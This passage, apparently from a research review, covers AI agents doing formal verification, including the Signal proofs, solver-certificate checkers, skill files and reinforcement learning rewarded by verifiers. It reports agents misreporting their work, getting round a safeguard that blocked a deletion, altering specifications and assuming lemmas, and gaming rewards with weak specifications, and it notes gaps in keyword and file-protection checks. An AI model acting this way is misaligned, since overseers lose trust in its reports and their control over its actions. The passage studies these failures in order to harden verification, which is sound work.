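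The second explanation would also fit the weak results with supplied formal specifications. The Nagini specifications describe an average of 1.2 functions per task, while the official fixes change nine, and Ma and colleagues suspect that they draw the agent's attention to one part of the job. The English versions, which can describe the rest without adding anything to prove, were the only form of help that clearly raised the agent's score on these tasks.

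## Where agents have verified real software, what did people supply?

Two projects published in November 2026 are the best evidence that agents can prove demanding properties of programs that actually run. Google DeepMind used agents to verify the core of libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes three verified programs, written entirely by agents, that check the answers of automatic solvers such as Z3. In both projects, experts chose the programs and approved the definition of correctness, whereas Luu's agents had to make those decisions alone.

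### Choosing the target and the property

DeepMind's researchers chose a program whose security goals cryptographers had already worked out. The proofs cover PQXDH, which lets two people agree on a secret key even if one is offline, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys during a conversation. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the theorems concern confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain compromises. For example, if someone briefly gets into a phone and copies its keys, earlier messages should stay secret, and so should later ones once the phone has exchanged fresh keys.

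A formal version of that goal has to specify what the attacker can do, including which keys they can steal and when. A theorem about an attacker who only listens to the traffic would be true, and Lean would accept it, but it would not cover an attacker who alters messages.

ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), about the DeepMind system of that name, reports that researchers and several language models wrote the specifications together and that human experts reviewed them all. Most of the effort went into writing and reviewing the specifications, not into the proofs. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* quotes the researchers' main lesson: "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". The researchers also called the work a "stress test for the literature", which suggests that published descriptions of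 the protocol did not settle every detail of the code.

The project took four weeks, but other people had started on the problem years earlier. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* says the company helped Signal analyse and improve PQXDH from 2023, then worked with Signal on a further addition, SPQR, from design to implementation. In April 2026, Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the organisation that develops Lean launched Signal Shot, a public project to verify the protocol and the whole app in Lean. DeepMind's researchers acknowledged that the earlier verification gave them a head start, according to Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026).

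Philipp's target was the solvers that verifiers rely on. If Z3 finds values that make a verification condition false, anyone can check them, but if it answers that there are none, there is nothing to inspect. One remedy is for the solver to write out a *certificate*, a list of small steps that a much simpler program can check. Suppose a solver says that these four conditions can't all be true:

```
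1.  x or y
2.  x or not y
3.  not x or y
4.  not x or not y
```

The certificate has two steps. The first cites conditions 1 and 2 to conclude that x is true, because if x were false, condition 1 would make y true and condition 2 would fail. The second uses that result and conditions 3 and 4 to derive a contradiction, because when x is true, condition 3 makes y true and condition 4 fails. The checker only has to follow the citations, so it needs no search.

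Verifying such a checker means proving that whenever it accepts a certificate, the conditions have no solution. For the simplest of the three checkers, the specification is 26 lines in Isabelle and 276 in Verus, while the verified Rust program is 7,677 lines. Because the specification is so much shorter than the program, such a checker is a far better target for verification than a Zstd decoder.

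Agents drafted these specifications too, mostly using Claude Opus 5.5. Philipp decided what to build and judged whether each specification matched what he meant, and other agents searched for counterexamples. He knew the subject well, having co-designed an earlier certificate format for one of the three kinds of solver in 2019. The specifications and their Verus counterparts total about 5,100 lines. The agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust for the Verus checkers, and no person reviewed the code or the proofs.

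A published standard can also supply the property to prove. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) describe verifying code in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, in close collaboration with the team that maintains it. Their released parts include the algorithms SHA-3 and ML-KEM, which public standards define in mathematical detail. Standards contain mistakes as well. Philipp found that one definition in the standard language for solvers had a misplaced parenthesis, and that another, read literally, gave different results from Z3 on 12,867 inputs.

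### From the proof to the program that runs

The Signal proofs are about machine code. DeepMind compiled libsignal for AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of Arm processors, and verified the resulting binary instead of the source. The idea is easiest to see with `max`, which a compiler could turn into three instructions:

```
cmp   w0, w1            // compare a with b
csel  w0, w0, w1, gt    // keep a if a > b, otherwise take b
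ret                     // return what is in w0
```

Someone first has to define in Lean what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. The theorem is then that if the machine starts with a in `w0` and b in `w1`, it finishes with a number in `w0` that satisfies the contract for `max`. A compiler bug that turned `gt` into `lt` would make this proof fail but would not affect a Verus proof of the Rust source.

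The extra assurance takes a great deal of proof. A binary has no Rust types to show which pieces of memory are separate, so this must be proved. Tom's Hardware reports 1.2 million lines of Lean for reasoning about the protocol and 5.3 million for the connection to the binary. Agents running a Gemini model generated these proofs, using instruction files the researchers had written for roles such as specification writer and proof worker.

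The theorem applies only to the binary that DeepMind checked, which was compiled for Linux with a small amount of supporting code. A build for another operating system or processor would contain different instructions and need its own proof, although much of the reasoning about the protocol could be reused.

Ho and colleagues used Aeneas to translate the Rust code into Lean, and agents wrote proofs about the translation. This approach requires less proof but more trust, because a user has to trust both Aeneas and the Rust compiler. According to Philipp, some of the proof steps rely on Lean's compiler as well as its small kernel.

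In Philipp's project, the Verus contracts are on the Rust functions that run, so the proofs can't diverge from the source as a separate model could. Agents also built a slower version of each checker in Isabelle, which generates a program from the verified definitions. The two versions share no code and depend on different compilers. For almost every query from Verus, the system counts the answer as certified only if both versions accept the certificate.

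Philipp then applied the checkers to their own verification. Verus had sent Z3 thousands of queries while verifying them, and modified versions of Z3 and Verus's log made it possible to check each answer. The checkers and 17 small example programs produced 3,726 queries, and the system certified all of them. It also confirmed that Verus had carried out the last stage of its translation correctly for each query. This took about as long as the original verification. Users therefore don't have to trust Z3 for these programs. But the examples were written by Philipp or an agent, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on other people's code.

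### Would the proofs notice a bug?

DeepMind tested the system by reintroducing two old, fixed bugs into libsignal. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* and Infobae report that the faulty versions could not be verified. That alone is modest evidence, since an agent can also fail to prove something true. ETV Bharat reports the stronger result that, in both cases, the system produced a machine-checked proof that the faulty version was insecure, so it had not merely given up.

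Luu's lemmas about valid cursors would have failed this test. However, the test used only two bugs, both of which the researchers already knew about, and a cryptographic library can go wrong in many other ways. The project found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it covered, so it doesn't show whether the method can find unknown bugs.

In a larger test of the same kind, a tool made 492 small changes to the verified code in Philipp's programs, counting only changes that compiled. Verification rejected 396 of them (80.5%). Many of the other 96 were harmless, since 25 changed code whose output another verified part checks anyway and ten did not change what the program does. But 19 were in example functions whose postcondition was missing or too weak to exclude the change.

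Another 32 survivors made a program reject more than it should, which exposes a gap in the specifications. The theorem about the simplest checker restricts only what the checker accepts, so a checker that rejected every certificate would satisfy the theorem. Only 14 worked examples and the benchmarks rule that out. Philipp points out that a checker with a hidden trigger for rejecting valid certificates would pass every automatic check in the project. He thinks a person reviewing the specification has to catch such a gap, for example by asking for a second theorem about what the checker must accept.

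Bugs in other people's software are better evidence that the property was worth proving, because they are exactly the errors that the agents' theorems rule out. The widely used checker drat-trim reads a number with a leading zero as octal, so it takes −010 to mean −8. Given the two conditions "8 is true" and "10 is false", with the second written as −010, it finds a contradiction and accepts a one-line proof that no solution exists. Philipp's checkers reject that proof. He found faults in three proof checkers and several solvers, including Z3, and reported most of them to the developers. Within three days, clasp's maintainers had fixed both faults he reported in that solver, and Z3's had fixed two of three.

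### What the agents' own checks missed

Philipp's agents often had convincing evidence for work that was wrong. In one test, somebody swapped two calls in a checker so that it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The checker still passed verification, because the proof covered the decision but not the code that printed it. After the agents extended the proof to cover which message the program prints, verification caught all 23 such changes.

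The tool that checks Verus's translation failed less obviously, because it reported complete success through six rounds of review while reviewers found real flaws in four of them. In the fourth, a reviewing agent built a file containing a symbol that two parts of the system read differently, and the system certified a false query. The parser for a third kind of query passed all the tests its agents had written, but those tests missed 15 of 18 deliberate faults. Three of the 15 could have led to a false proof, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to".

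In another case, a loop meant to compare two sets of files had the wrong file names, so it compared nothing and reported no differences. This is the testing counterpart of a vacuous proof. The agent responsible for combining the work found and reported the mistake itself.

Philipp also planted faults to test the safeguards, and found six gaps. All seven empty tests passed, including a skipped test, a file compared with itself and a trivially true lemma. A search for forbidden keywords missed an `external_body` marker split across two lines and an `assume(false)` in an included file with an unusual extension, so searching the source for such shortcuts is less reliable than it sounds. Agents couldn't edit an approved specification with their editing tools, but they could change it with an ordinary shell command.

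Some agents also gave false accounts of their work or went around a rule. Philipp asked one agent to attack the system, and it altered the function that prints the verdict, then reported that it had created nothing. Another had a legitimate reason to delete an old branch of the project, but when a safeguard blocked the deletion, it tried a lower-level command that the safeguard didn't cover.

Philipp concludes that agents produce plausible evidence for incorrect work and that "only checks they cannot influence are evidence". His examples support the first claim well. The second is stricter than they require, since an agent found the loop that compared nothing. Agents' checks can help find mistakes, even if a clean report from them proves little. Philipp doesn't claim that the agents were trying to deceive anyone, and says he can't tell honest errors from gaming in his data.

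His own system doesn't fully meet the standard either. He fixed the six gaps, but the safeguards still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could in principle rewrite both a protected file and the record that protects it. Nearly all the agents also used one model, and reviewers built on the same model may miss the same errors. This is less of a problem for the proofs, because separate tools check them, but no such tools check the specifications or the reviews.

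In the Signal project, agents audited the proofs and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to examine. By Philipp's standard, the agents' selection is weak evidence about the other 99%. That weakness matters less here because Lean checked the proofs and the experts reviewed every specification, regardless of what the agents flagged.

### What stayed unproved

According to Libnanews, the 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal depend on about 26,000 lines that readers have to take on trust, including the specifications and the description of the machine. Agents wrote the first definitions of the processor's instructions, so part of what readers have to trust is also the agents' work. If one of these definitions were wrong, the theorem would describe a processor that behaves differently from the real one. A natural check would be to run the same instructions on a real processor and compare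 the results.

The proofs also assume that low-level cryptographic components meet their contracts. SHA-3 and ML-KEM are components of this kind, so a project like the one on SymCrypt could in principle supply some of the missing proofs. But no proof about code can show that an encryption method is hard to break, so that remains a mathematical assumption. DeepMind's theorem also covers only the library, so it would still hold if someone added code to the app that copied messages before encrypting them.

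According to Philipp, users of his checkers must still trust the specifications, Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, the code that reads input files, and the early stages of Verus's translation. Some of the input code has not been read by anyone, so trust in it rests on testing and, in most cases, on a second implementation. The version of Verus he used has three known bugs that let it accept a function with a false postcondition. His programs don't use the features involved, and the Isabelle versions don't depend on Verus.

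### Where the experts stepped in

Smaller trials give a better view of what directing an agent is like day to day. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) tried to build a small SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions like the four above. Spiwack, who works for the software consultancy Tweag and has a doctorate in this area, wrote the specifications in Rocq and left nearly all the code and every proof to an agent. Rocq then translated the verified code into OCaml, and the result runs as an ordinary command-line program. The code that reads the input and handles the command line had no specification.

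Spiwack ended up with a working solver and a proof file of more than 7,000 lines, but a good specification was hard to write. The solver's property is simple to state, but the main invariant needed for the proof took about 50 lines. Spiwack at first left out parts of the invariant, so the agent spent a long time on proofs that could not succeed. The agent helped by constructing counterexamples that showed him what was missing. It was also good at adding a small lemma in another file when a proof needed one, and at repairing proofs after a change to the program, which people find slow and tedious.

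Spiwack had to watch the agent closely for the rest. It altered his specifications, assumed lemmas instead of proving them and made the code less efficient to simplify a proof. Once it duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a revised version was correct. He advises keeping the important statements separate from the long proofs, so that a reader can see any change to them. He still had to read the code, because a specification of the result doesn't cover speed.

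He estimates that the work went much faster than writing the program and its proof by hand, but slower than writing just the program. He usually used up a week's allowance of model time in under two days. A cheaper model did very badly. He guesses that the proofs cost about a hundred times as much to generate as the code.

An older report, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, describes a similar division of labour in 2025. A researcher at Galois, a verification company, had Claude Code formalise a 2009 paper of his on reasoning about concurrent programs. The paper supplied the definitions and theorems, and the result was a mathematical theory in Lean, without a running program. The researcher acted as a "project manager", telling the agent to work through a plan one stage at a time, and got about halfway, with 2,535 lines of Lean.

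Most of the agent's errors needed only a small hint from the researcher, because Lean rejected them and its error messages helped the agent fix them. The errors that took the most time were conceptual ones that Lean accepted. The agent would write its misunderstanding into a comment, later read the comment as fact, and build more work on it. The researcher needed his own experience to recognise these errors, and undoing them took so long that he thought the project had probably gone slower than it would have by hand.

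Models have improved a great deal since then, and the agents that proved thousands of Iris lemmas in 2026 needed no such help with individual proofs. But the Galois researcher had the most trouble with wrong definitions, which better proving doesn't remove, because a model can prove valid theorems about a wrong definition. Spiwack had the same problem a year later, when his own invariant was incomplete. So did Philipp, whose reviewers kept finding flaws in definitions that had passed every automatic check.

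Estimates of the time saved vary widely. Slides by Lean from June 2026 describe a proof about the borrow checker of Move, a programming language, that took 27 working days with AI, against an estimated five to six months without. DeepMind's researchers compare their four weeks with the years that expert teams have historically needed. No project was done both with and without AI, so each figure compares a real duration with an estimate. As a reason for caution, the Galois report cites a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

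### Successes that people chose to publish

These projects show that agents can do this work, but not how often they succeed. Luu counted the outcomes in every condition of his experiment, whereas a team that fails to verify a library after four weeks may never report the failure. Philipp says that the episodes in his own account don't show how often such things happen. Spiwack and the Galois researcher did publish mixed results, but each describes a single project.

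The costs are mostly unknown. DeepMind did the Signal work for free as research, and Google declined to say what it cost. Philipp ran his final measurements on one laptop, but he didn't try to limit his use of models while building the system and gives no figure for that use. Without these numbers, a small company can't tell whether it could afford to do the same.

Several of the people involved also have an interest in the result. Pushmeet Kohli and Swarat Chaudhuri, who presented the Signal work for DeepMind, sit on the steering committee of CSLib, a Lean library for verified software that Signal Shot uses. Cryspen sells verification, and Spiwack admits he has services to sell too. His interest could bias him the opposite way from DeepMind's, since a consultancy benefits if clients believe agents still need experts. Such bias is less of a risk for proofs than for most results, because anyone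 can rerun the checker on them. DeepMind has said it will publish its specification and proof, and Philipp's results can be rechecked on a laptop, but judging whether the specifications are right still takes an expert.

None of the projects tested how much the experts contributed. A test would give the same agents libsignal and Lean without specifications or reviewers, then compare what they chose to prove with what was proved with the experts' help. Luu's experiment came close to testing agents without that help, but it used a different program and a less capable set-up. The experts may have been essential, or the agents might have found some of the same properties in the published protocol descriptions, which state security goals far more explicitly than the Zstd RFC states where decoders go wrong.

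## Do documentation, skill files or training teach agents to verify usefully?

In the projects that verified real software, experts decided what was worth proving. If they could write down how they decide, an agent could read it and work without them. A text about a verification tool can explain how to run it, how to write in its language, and how to judge which properties are worth proving. Luu's agents mostly lacked that judgment, but most texts written for agents cover the first two.

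The most direct evidence comes from Luu's Verus condition, where the agents had the tool and its documentation. They wrote lemmas that Verus accepted, so they could run the tool and write its language at least at a basic level. But they didn't attach contracts to their own decoders' functions, although Luu could see from the tutorial that this was the tool's purpose. The documentation wasn't enough to get the agents to verify their code. It may have helped them with the syntax, but Luu ran no Verus agents without it for comparison.

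Documentation may be more useful when the task already determines what to specify, as it did for the agents that wrote Verus specifications for contest problems. Those agents also had the documentation, and the best model got most of the specifications right.

### Four skill files about testing

Luu also gave some agents skill files. Codex suggested three of the four when Luu asked it to find relevant skills, and Luu wrote the other in about two minutes. All four are about testing, so they provide only indirect evidence about verification. The two tasks are fairly similar, though, because a tester also has to work out where a program might be wrong and what check would reveal it.

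| Skill file | Runs that opened it, out of 160 | Place among the 30 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hegel (official skill for the library) | 157 | 27 |
| Trail of Bits (property-based testing) | 108 | 21 |
| ECC (Rust testing) | 153 | 10 |
| Luu's own | not reported | 1 |

The Hegel skill and the Rust reference it loads come to more than 20,000 tokens, and agents reread them so often that a medium-effort run took in about 900,000 extra tokens. Runs with the skill cost 26% more at medium effort and 41% more at xhigh than runs where agents were told to use Hegel but didn't have the skill. Rereading accounted for 16 and 18 percentage points of those increases, and extra work prescribed by the skill accounted for the rest. The agents wrote more tests, but mostly to check that malformed input doesn't crash the decoder, which they already tested too much, or that simple data survives compression and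 decompression. The extra tests didn't cover the parts where bugs were common. Correctness was slightly lower with the skill, though the difference could be chance.

About a third of the agents never opened the Trail of Bits skill. The skill recommends the Proptest library but instructs the agent to get approval before adding a dependency. No one was available to give approval, so the agents that read the skill didn't use Proptest.

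ECC, a skill from a collection with 250,000 stars on GitHub, scored close to the default. Luu thinks this score is misleading. The seven agents that never opened the skill all passed every hidden test, and so did nine that opened it too late for it to have much effect. Without those 16 runs, ECC would fall to just below Creusot, which ranked 18th. Among the remaining agents, those that read the skill earlier wrote more tests and produced correct programs less often. The skill's instructions call for test-driven development, which also did badly as a separate condition.

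If each run had a 70% chance of success, 16 successes in a row would happen about 0.3% of the time. But Luu noticed the pattern after seeing the results, and the agents chose when to open the file. They may have been less likely to look for help when their work was going well. The pattern is some evidence that ECC did harm, but it is weaker than if agents had been randomly assigned to read the file.

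Luu's own skill gives the agent five short instructions. The first is to think, before writing any code, about where subtle bugs are likely. For each area, the agent should name the likely mistakes and the other plausible readings of the RFC, then find a check that gives different results for them, preferably using asymmetric data or values on both sides of a boundary. Other instructions are to rederive risky results without looking at the code and to generate random inputs that get past the decoder's first error checks.

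This skill comes closest to conveying judgment. A palindrome fails its first point because it gives the same result in both directions. A proof that a cursor stays in bounds would fail it too. Agents followed only part of the advice. More of them wrote meaningful randomised tests, but they almost never did the independent derivation. The skill ranked first, though that may be due to chance.

### Why some skill files help

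Luu noticed that the other skills read like tutorials for people. He suspects a model that already knows the subject instead needs a few statements that steer it away from its usual mistakes. He also tried two skills that companies publish for their own products, and both made results worse, though he hasn't published the details.

Controlled studies outside verification give his suspicion some support. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) tested 31 public skills for web development on 1,000 tasks with four models. Adding a skill lowered the average success rate by 1.3% to 4.2% and raised token costs by 72% to 394%. Among the skills that helped, rules about what to avoid worked better than long examples. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), which ran agents on software repositories with and without skills, found that a skill's value depends on whether it supplies a procedure that the agent doesn't already follow.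 It also found that templates could interfere with the task's instructions.

But skills can also help a lot. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents skills that experts had selected for each of 87 tasks. The average pass rate across 18 combinations of model and coding tool rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 percentage points in natural science, 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. These figures probably overstate how much a typical skill helps, because the benchmark's maintainers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

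Li and colleagues suggest that skills help more in fields whose procedures are rare in training data. If that is right, a good skill for Verus could help more than one for unit testing, which models already know. Somebody who understands verification would probably have to write it. When agents wrote their own skills before starting a task, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no skill, partly because they sometimes stated wrong things confidently.

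Most of this evidence also depends on somebody having already picked the right skill. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), which has not yet reported results, will compare a hand-picked skill with one the agent has to find in an installed library. The 52 runs in which agents ignored the Trail of Bits skill suggest the difference could be large.

### Skill files for verification tools

Getting an agent to run a verifier is easier than getting it to verify usefully. In *FM Meets AI*, Beyer, Lemberger and Wachowitz describe four skills that give agents access to more than 60 verifiers and 20 test generators. One looks up what each tool can do. Another uses the results of verification competitions to find the best tool for a kind of program, and a third runs that tool in a container, so nobody has to install it by hand. The last explains how to write C and Java code in a form the verifiers accept.

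Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, attempted five use cases, first without the skills and then with them. In one, a user asked whether a C program containing a linked list was memory-safe. Without the skills, the agent found no verifier on the machine and ran checks built into the compiler, which can find memory errors but can't rule them out. With the skills, it looked up which verifier had done best on linked lists and ran that one. It correctly answered that the program was safe both times, but it had a proof only when it used the skills.

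In the memory-safety case, the agent didn't have to choose a property, because memory safety means the same thing for every C program. In another case, it checked whether a logical formula had a solution, so the user had supplied the whole question. Two of the remaining cases were requests for information about tools or research papers. Beyer and colleagues measured cost only in these two cases, where it fell from $0.18 to $0.09 and from $0.61 to $0.45. The savings therefore come from faster lookups and aren't evidence about verification.

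Only one case required the agent to state properties. The user asked it to generate a Java method, write suitable preconditions and postconditions, and check them. Without the skills, the agent wrote the method in Java and then a separate Dafny program to confirm the algorithm. As in many of Luu's runs, the proof didn't cover the code that would run, and the user had to ask for the Java code itself. With the skills, the agent wrote the Java program in a checkable form from the start, and the verifier accepted it.

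Beyer and colleagues conclude that guidance helps more before an agent writes code than when it calls the tool. That is plausible, and Luu's agents did leave their formal work until late. But the conclusion is based on a single example, and nobody checked whether the conditions the agent wrote would have ruled out a wrong program. Luu's agents also had their tools already installed, so they didn't have the installation problem that the skills solve.

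Other projects use skills to help ensure that a proof is genuine once somebody has fixed its goal. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) gives a Verus agent six small tools. One checks whether the code verifies, another counts the obligations still unproved, and four search for existing lemmas so that the agent doesn't invent them. *FLARE* (2026) has Lean skills for proving that one formulation of an optimisation problem can replace another. The skills include a template with comments on how to model the problem, and the prompt tells the agent to open the skills instead of letting it decide whether to do so.

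### A Verus skill for linked lists

*Fewer Assumptions by Design* (Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut, 2026) describes the most detailed attempt to put verification expertise into a skill. It concerns doubly linked lists in Rust, where each element links to the next and the previous one. These lists are hard to verify because a change to one link can break the whole list.

The skill has seven steps, from reading the code to reporting bugs. It includes contract templates, common Verus pitfalls and a guide to interpreting failed proofs. Every clause in a contract must correspond to a requirement in the list's written description, and the agent must never weaken a specification to hide a bug. But the user has to name the property to prove. In all six reported runs, the property was that following the links forwards from the first element reaches the last, and following them backwards from the last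 reaches the first.

| List stored in | Model | `assume` statements | Axioms | How precisely contracts fix the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array | Codex 5.2 | 46 | 0 | low |
| Array | Claude 4.8, asked for a full proof | 0 | 0 | low |
| Array | Claude 4.8 | 0 | 0 | high |
| Array | Claude 4.6 | 18 | 1 | high |
| Rust's standard list | Claude 4.6 | 0 | 8 | high |
| SlotMap | Claude 4.6 | 0 | 8 | high |

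Claude 4.8 twice produced a complete proof about the code that runs, which no Verus agent in Luu's experiment did. But the skill did not reliably lead to such proofs. Codex left 46 assumptions despite being told to minimize them. The last two runs contain no `assume`, but they rely on unproved contracts for the functions that touch the data, so they could not reveal a bug in those functions.

Even a complete proof could be of a weak specification. The contracts in the second row mostly specify which elements are in the list and which come first and last. Inserting 4 after 1 in the list 1, 2, 3 should give 1, 4, 2, 3, but 1, 2, 4, 3 would also satisfy a contract of that kind. In the other Claude 4.8 run, the agent used the same skill and specified the exact order. Each prompt was run only once, so the difference could be due to the wording or to chance.

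Antoneac and colleagues did not run the same models without the skill. In an earlier session without it, Claude reduced 75 assumptions to 11 in a couple of hours, with repeated prompting from the user. The complete proofs with the skill took 40 and 50 minutes. This apparently large improvement may not be due to the skill alone, because the earlier session aimed at a broader set of properties and may have used a different version of Claude. A fair test would give the same agent the same task with and without the skill, but no such comparison seems to have been published for Lean, Verus or Dafny.

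### Training against a verifier

Agents ignore parts of the instructions they read, so training the model might work better. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. A verifier seems well suited to providing the rewards because it checks every input and needs no human judge.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained open Qwen models on two tasks. In annotation repair, the model gets a correct program and its specification and writes the invariants and hints for the proof. In code generation, it gets only the specification and writes both the program and the proof. The problems come from DafnyBench, which contains Dafny programs written by people, and from SWE-PROOF's Nagini models of Python bug fixes.

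The model has up to 20 turns, takes one action in each, and is scored on its best submission. It can run the verifier and see which conditions failed, run the program on an input, check whether it has broken a rule, or submit its work. In code generation it can also call a second model, trained only on annotation repair, which rewrites the proof without changing the program.

If the reward were simply 1 for a verified program and 0 for anything else, most early attempts would get 0. That is a problem because the training method compares several attempts at the same task, eight for the largest model, and reinforces those that scored above the group's average. If all eight get 0, the model learns nothing from them. The reward therefore gives credit for partial proofs:

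```
score =  share of proof obligations met (0 to 1)
       + 2  if the program verifies without breaking a rule
       − 1  if the specification has changed
       − 3  if the proof assumes what it should prove
```

A proof obligation is one condition that the verifier must establish, such as a postcondition or the safety of an array access. For code generation, postconditions have a weight of 1, and preconditions at calls and safety conditions have a weight of 0.5. If a task has four postconditions and two array accesses, and a program fails only one postcondition, its weighted share of proved obligations is (1 × 3/4 + 0.5 × 2/2) / 1.5, or about 0.83. A program that fails two postconditions gets 0.67, so the model can learn that the first program was better. The environment counts the obligations before the model starts, so adding trivial ones doesn't raise the score.

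The penalties discourage the usual shortcuts. A program that verifies only because the model changed the specification can score at most 0. One that relies on `assume` can score at most −2, which is worse than the −1.5 for submitting nothing.

For annotation repair, the reward also depends on whether the model's annotations are strong enough to prove the invariants and assertions in a reference proof, which the model never sees. This rewards useful intermediate steps even if the whole proof fails.

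### How much the training helped

These are the shares of unseen DafnyBench tasks that the largest model, with 35 billion parameters, completed after different kinds of training:

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Reward for a complete proof only | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Reward with partial credit | 76.7% | 93.5% |

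Partial credit made little difference to annotation repair but a large difference to code generation, where complete failures are more common. Imitating finished proofs made the model worse. On SWE-PROOF, code generation rose from 56.3% to 100% and annotation repair from 3.1% to 68.8%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Ma and colleagues chose which version of each model to report by its score on the same unseen tasks. They did this for every kind of training, so comparisons between the kinds of training are fairer than the absolute figures.

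The model also improved on Verus, which was not part of this training, so some of what it learned applies to other verifiers. On a set of small Verus programs, its success rate rose from 17.2% to 36.6% for code generation, but only from 9.5% to 13.1% for annotation repair. But larger commercial models were already good at the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 97.6% of the DafnyBench code generation tasks, so the training mainly brought a smaller open model close to that level.

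In another test, the model had to submit a patch for the Python repository along with its proof. The share of issues it resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5% after training. The reward in this test also counted how many of the project's tests the patch passed, so the rise doesn't show that learning to prove things made the model better at fixing bugs. Without the second model's help, the share rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no clear trend during training.

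In all of these tasks, the model receives the specification and must return it unchanged, with the same penalty for adding a clause as for removing one. If a task used the contract for max without its third clause, a program that always returned the largest integer would earn the full score of 3, and a model that added the missing clause would lose points. This rule is a sensible way to stop a model from making its own task easier, but it gives the model no practice in deciding what to prove.

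### What a reward for useful properties would need

If the model writes the specification and the reward depends only on whether the verifier accepts it, training should produce more of what Luu saw. In *Re:Form* (2025), the model did learn to write weak specifications that the Dafny verifier accepted trivially, so the researchers added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference.

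*SpecRL* tests specifications against wrong outputs instead of a reference. Half of its reward is for a specification that compiles and verifies, and the other half depends on the share of wrong outputs the specification rejects. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training raised the share of wrong outputs rejected from 18.2% to 24.3%, and the share of programs that verified from about 5.4% to 10.4%. Both parts of the reward were necessary. When the researchers trained a smaller model without the requirement to verify, its specifications rejected more wrong outputs but verified less often than before training.

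Even so, this reward favours easy proofs. A verified specification that rejects a quarter of the wrong outputs scores 0.625, while a perfect one whose proof fails scores 0.20. A model that is unlikely to complete the harder proof will therefore score higher on average with the weaker specification. Partial credit for proof obligations, as in the training on DafnyBench, might reduce this incentive, but nobody appears to have combined it with this reward.

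*SpecRL* also treats the existing program's outputs as correct, so a specification that describes a bug can get the highest score. A reward for useful properties would need correct outputs from a source other than the program.

Luu's own runs could supply realistic mistakes, since they produced thousands of decoders, many of them faulty, with the same few faults recurring. A reward could require that a property hold for a correct decoder and then count how many of the faulty ones violate it. The lemma about three distances inside a window would earn nothing, because no decoder can violate it. A lower limit on the sequence count would also earn nothing for the fault where a decoder uses OR instead of addition, but the exact formula would earn credit. The property would have to be a contract on the code that runs, since otherwise an agent could earn the reward for a correct statement and still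 submit a faulty decoder.

The agent must not see the faulty programs, or it could write a property that excludes those and little else. Someone would also need to build such a collection for many kinds of software, because a model trained only on Zstd might learn only where Zstd decoders go wrong. A reward based on known faults would also undervalue a proof that rules out a bug nobody has seen yet.

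Luu takes the single run in which Kani caught a real bug as a sign that training could work, because reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to build on. But at a rate of one in 160, a group of eight attempts would include a success only about 5% of the time. Training would probably have to reward smaller steps at first, such as attaching a contract to a risky function, and it would have to reward the right ones. A chatbot pointed Luu to three papers on training models to write tests, but he found that the models were trained to write conventional unit tests, which he considers part of the problem.
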